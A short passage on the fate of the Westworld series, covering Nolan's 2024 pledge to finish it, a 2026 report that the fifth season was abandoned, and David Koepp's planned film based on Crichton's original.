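When The Hollywood Reporter asked Nolan in 2024 whether he still planned to finish the story, he answered "100 percent", according to GamesRadar+'s *Westworld creator promises fans the show will "100%" be completed somehow*. He pointed out that *Interstellar*, the 2014 film he co-wrote, had taken eight years and a change of director. But in May 2026, TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp* described the fifth season as abandoned. Koepp's film won't complete the story either. Film Stories' *Westworld remake in the offing; David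 Koepp writing the script* reports that he is going back to Crichton's original, which has no Rehoboam.
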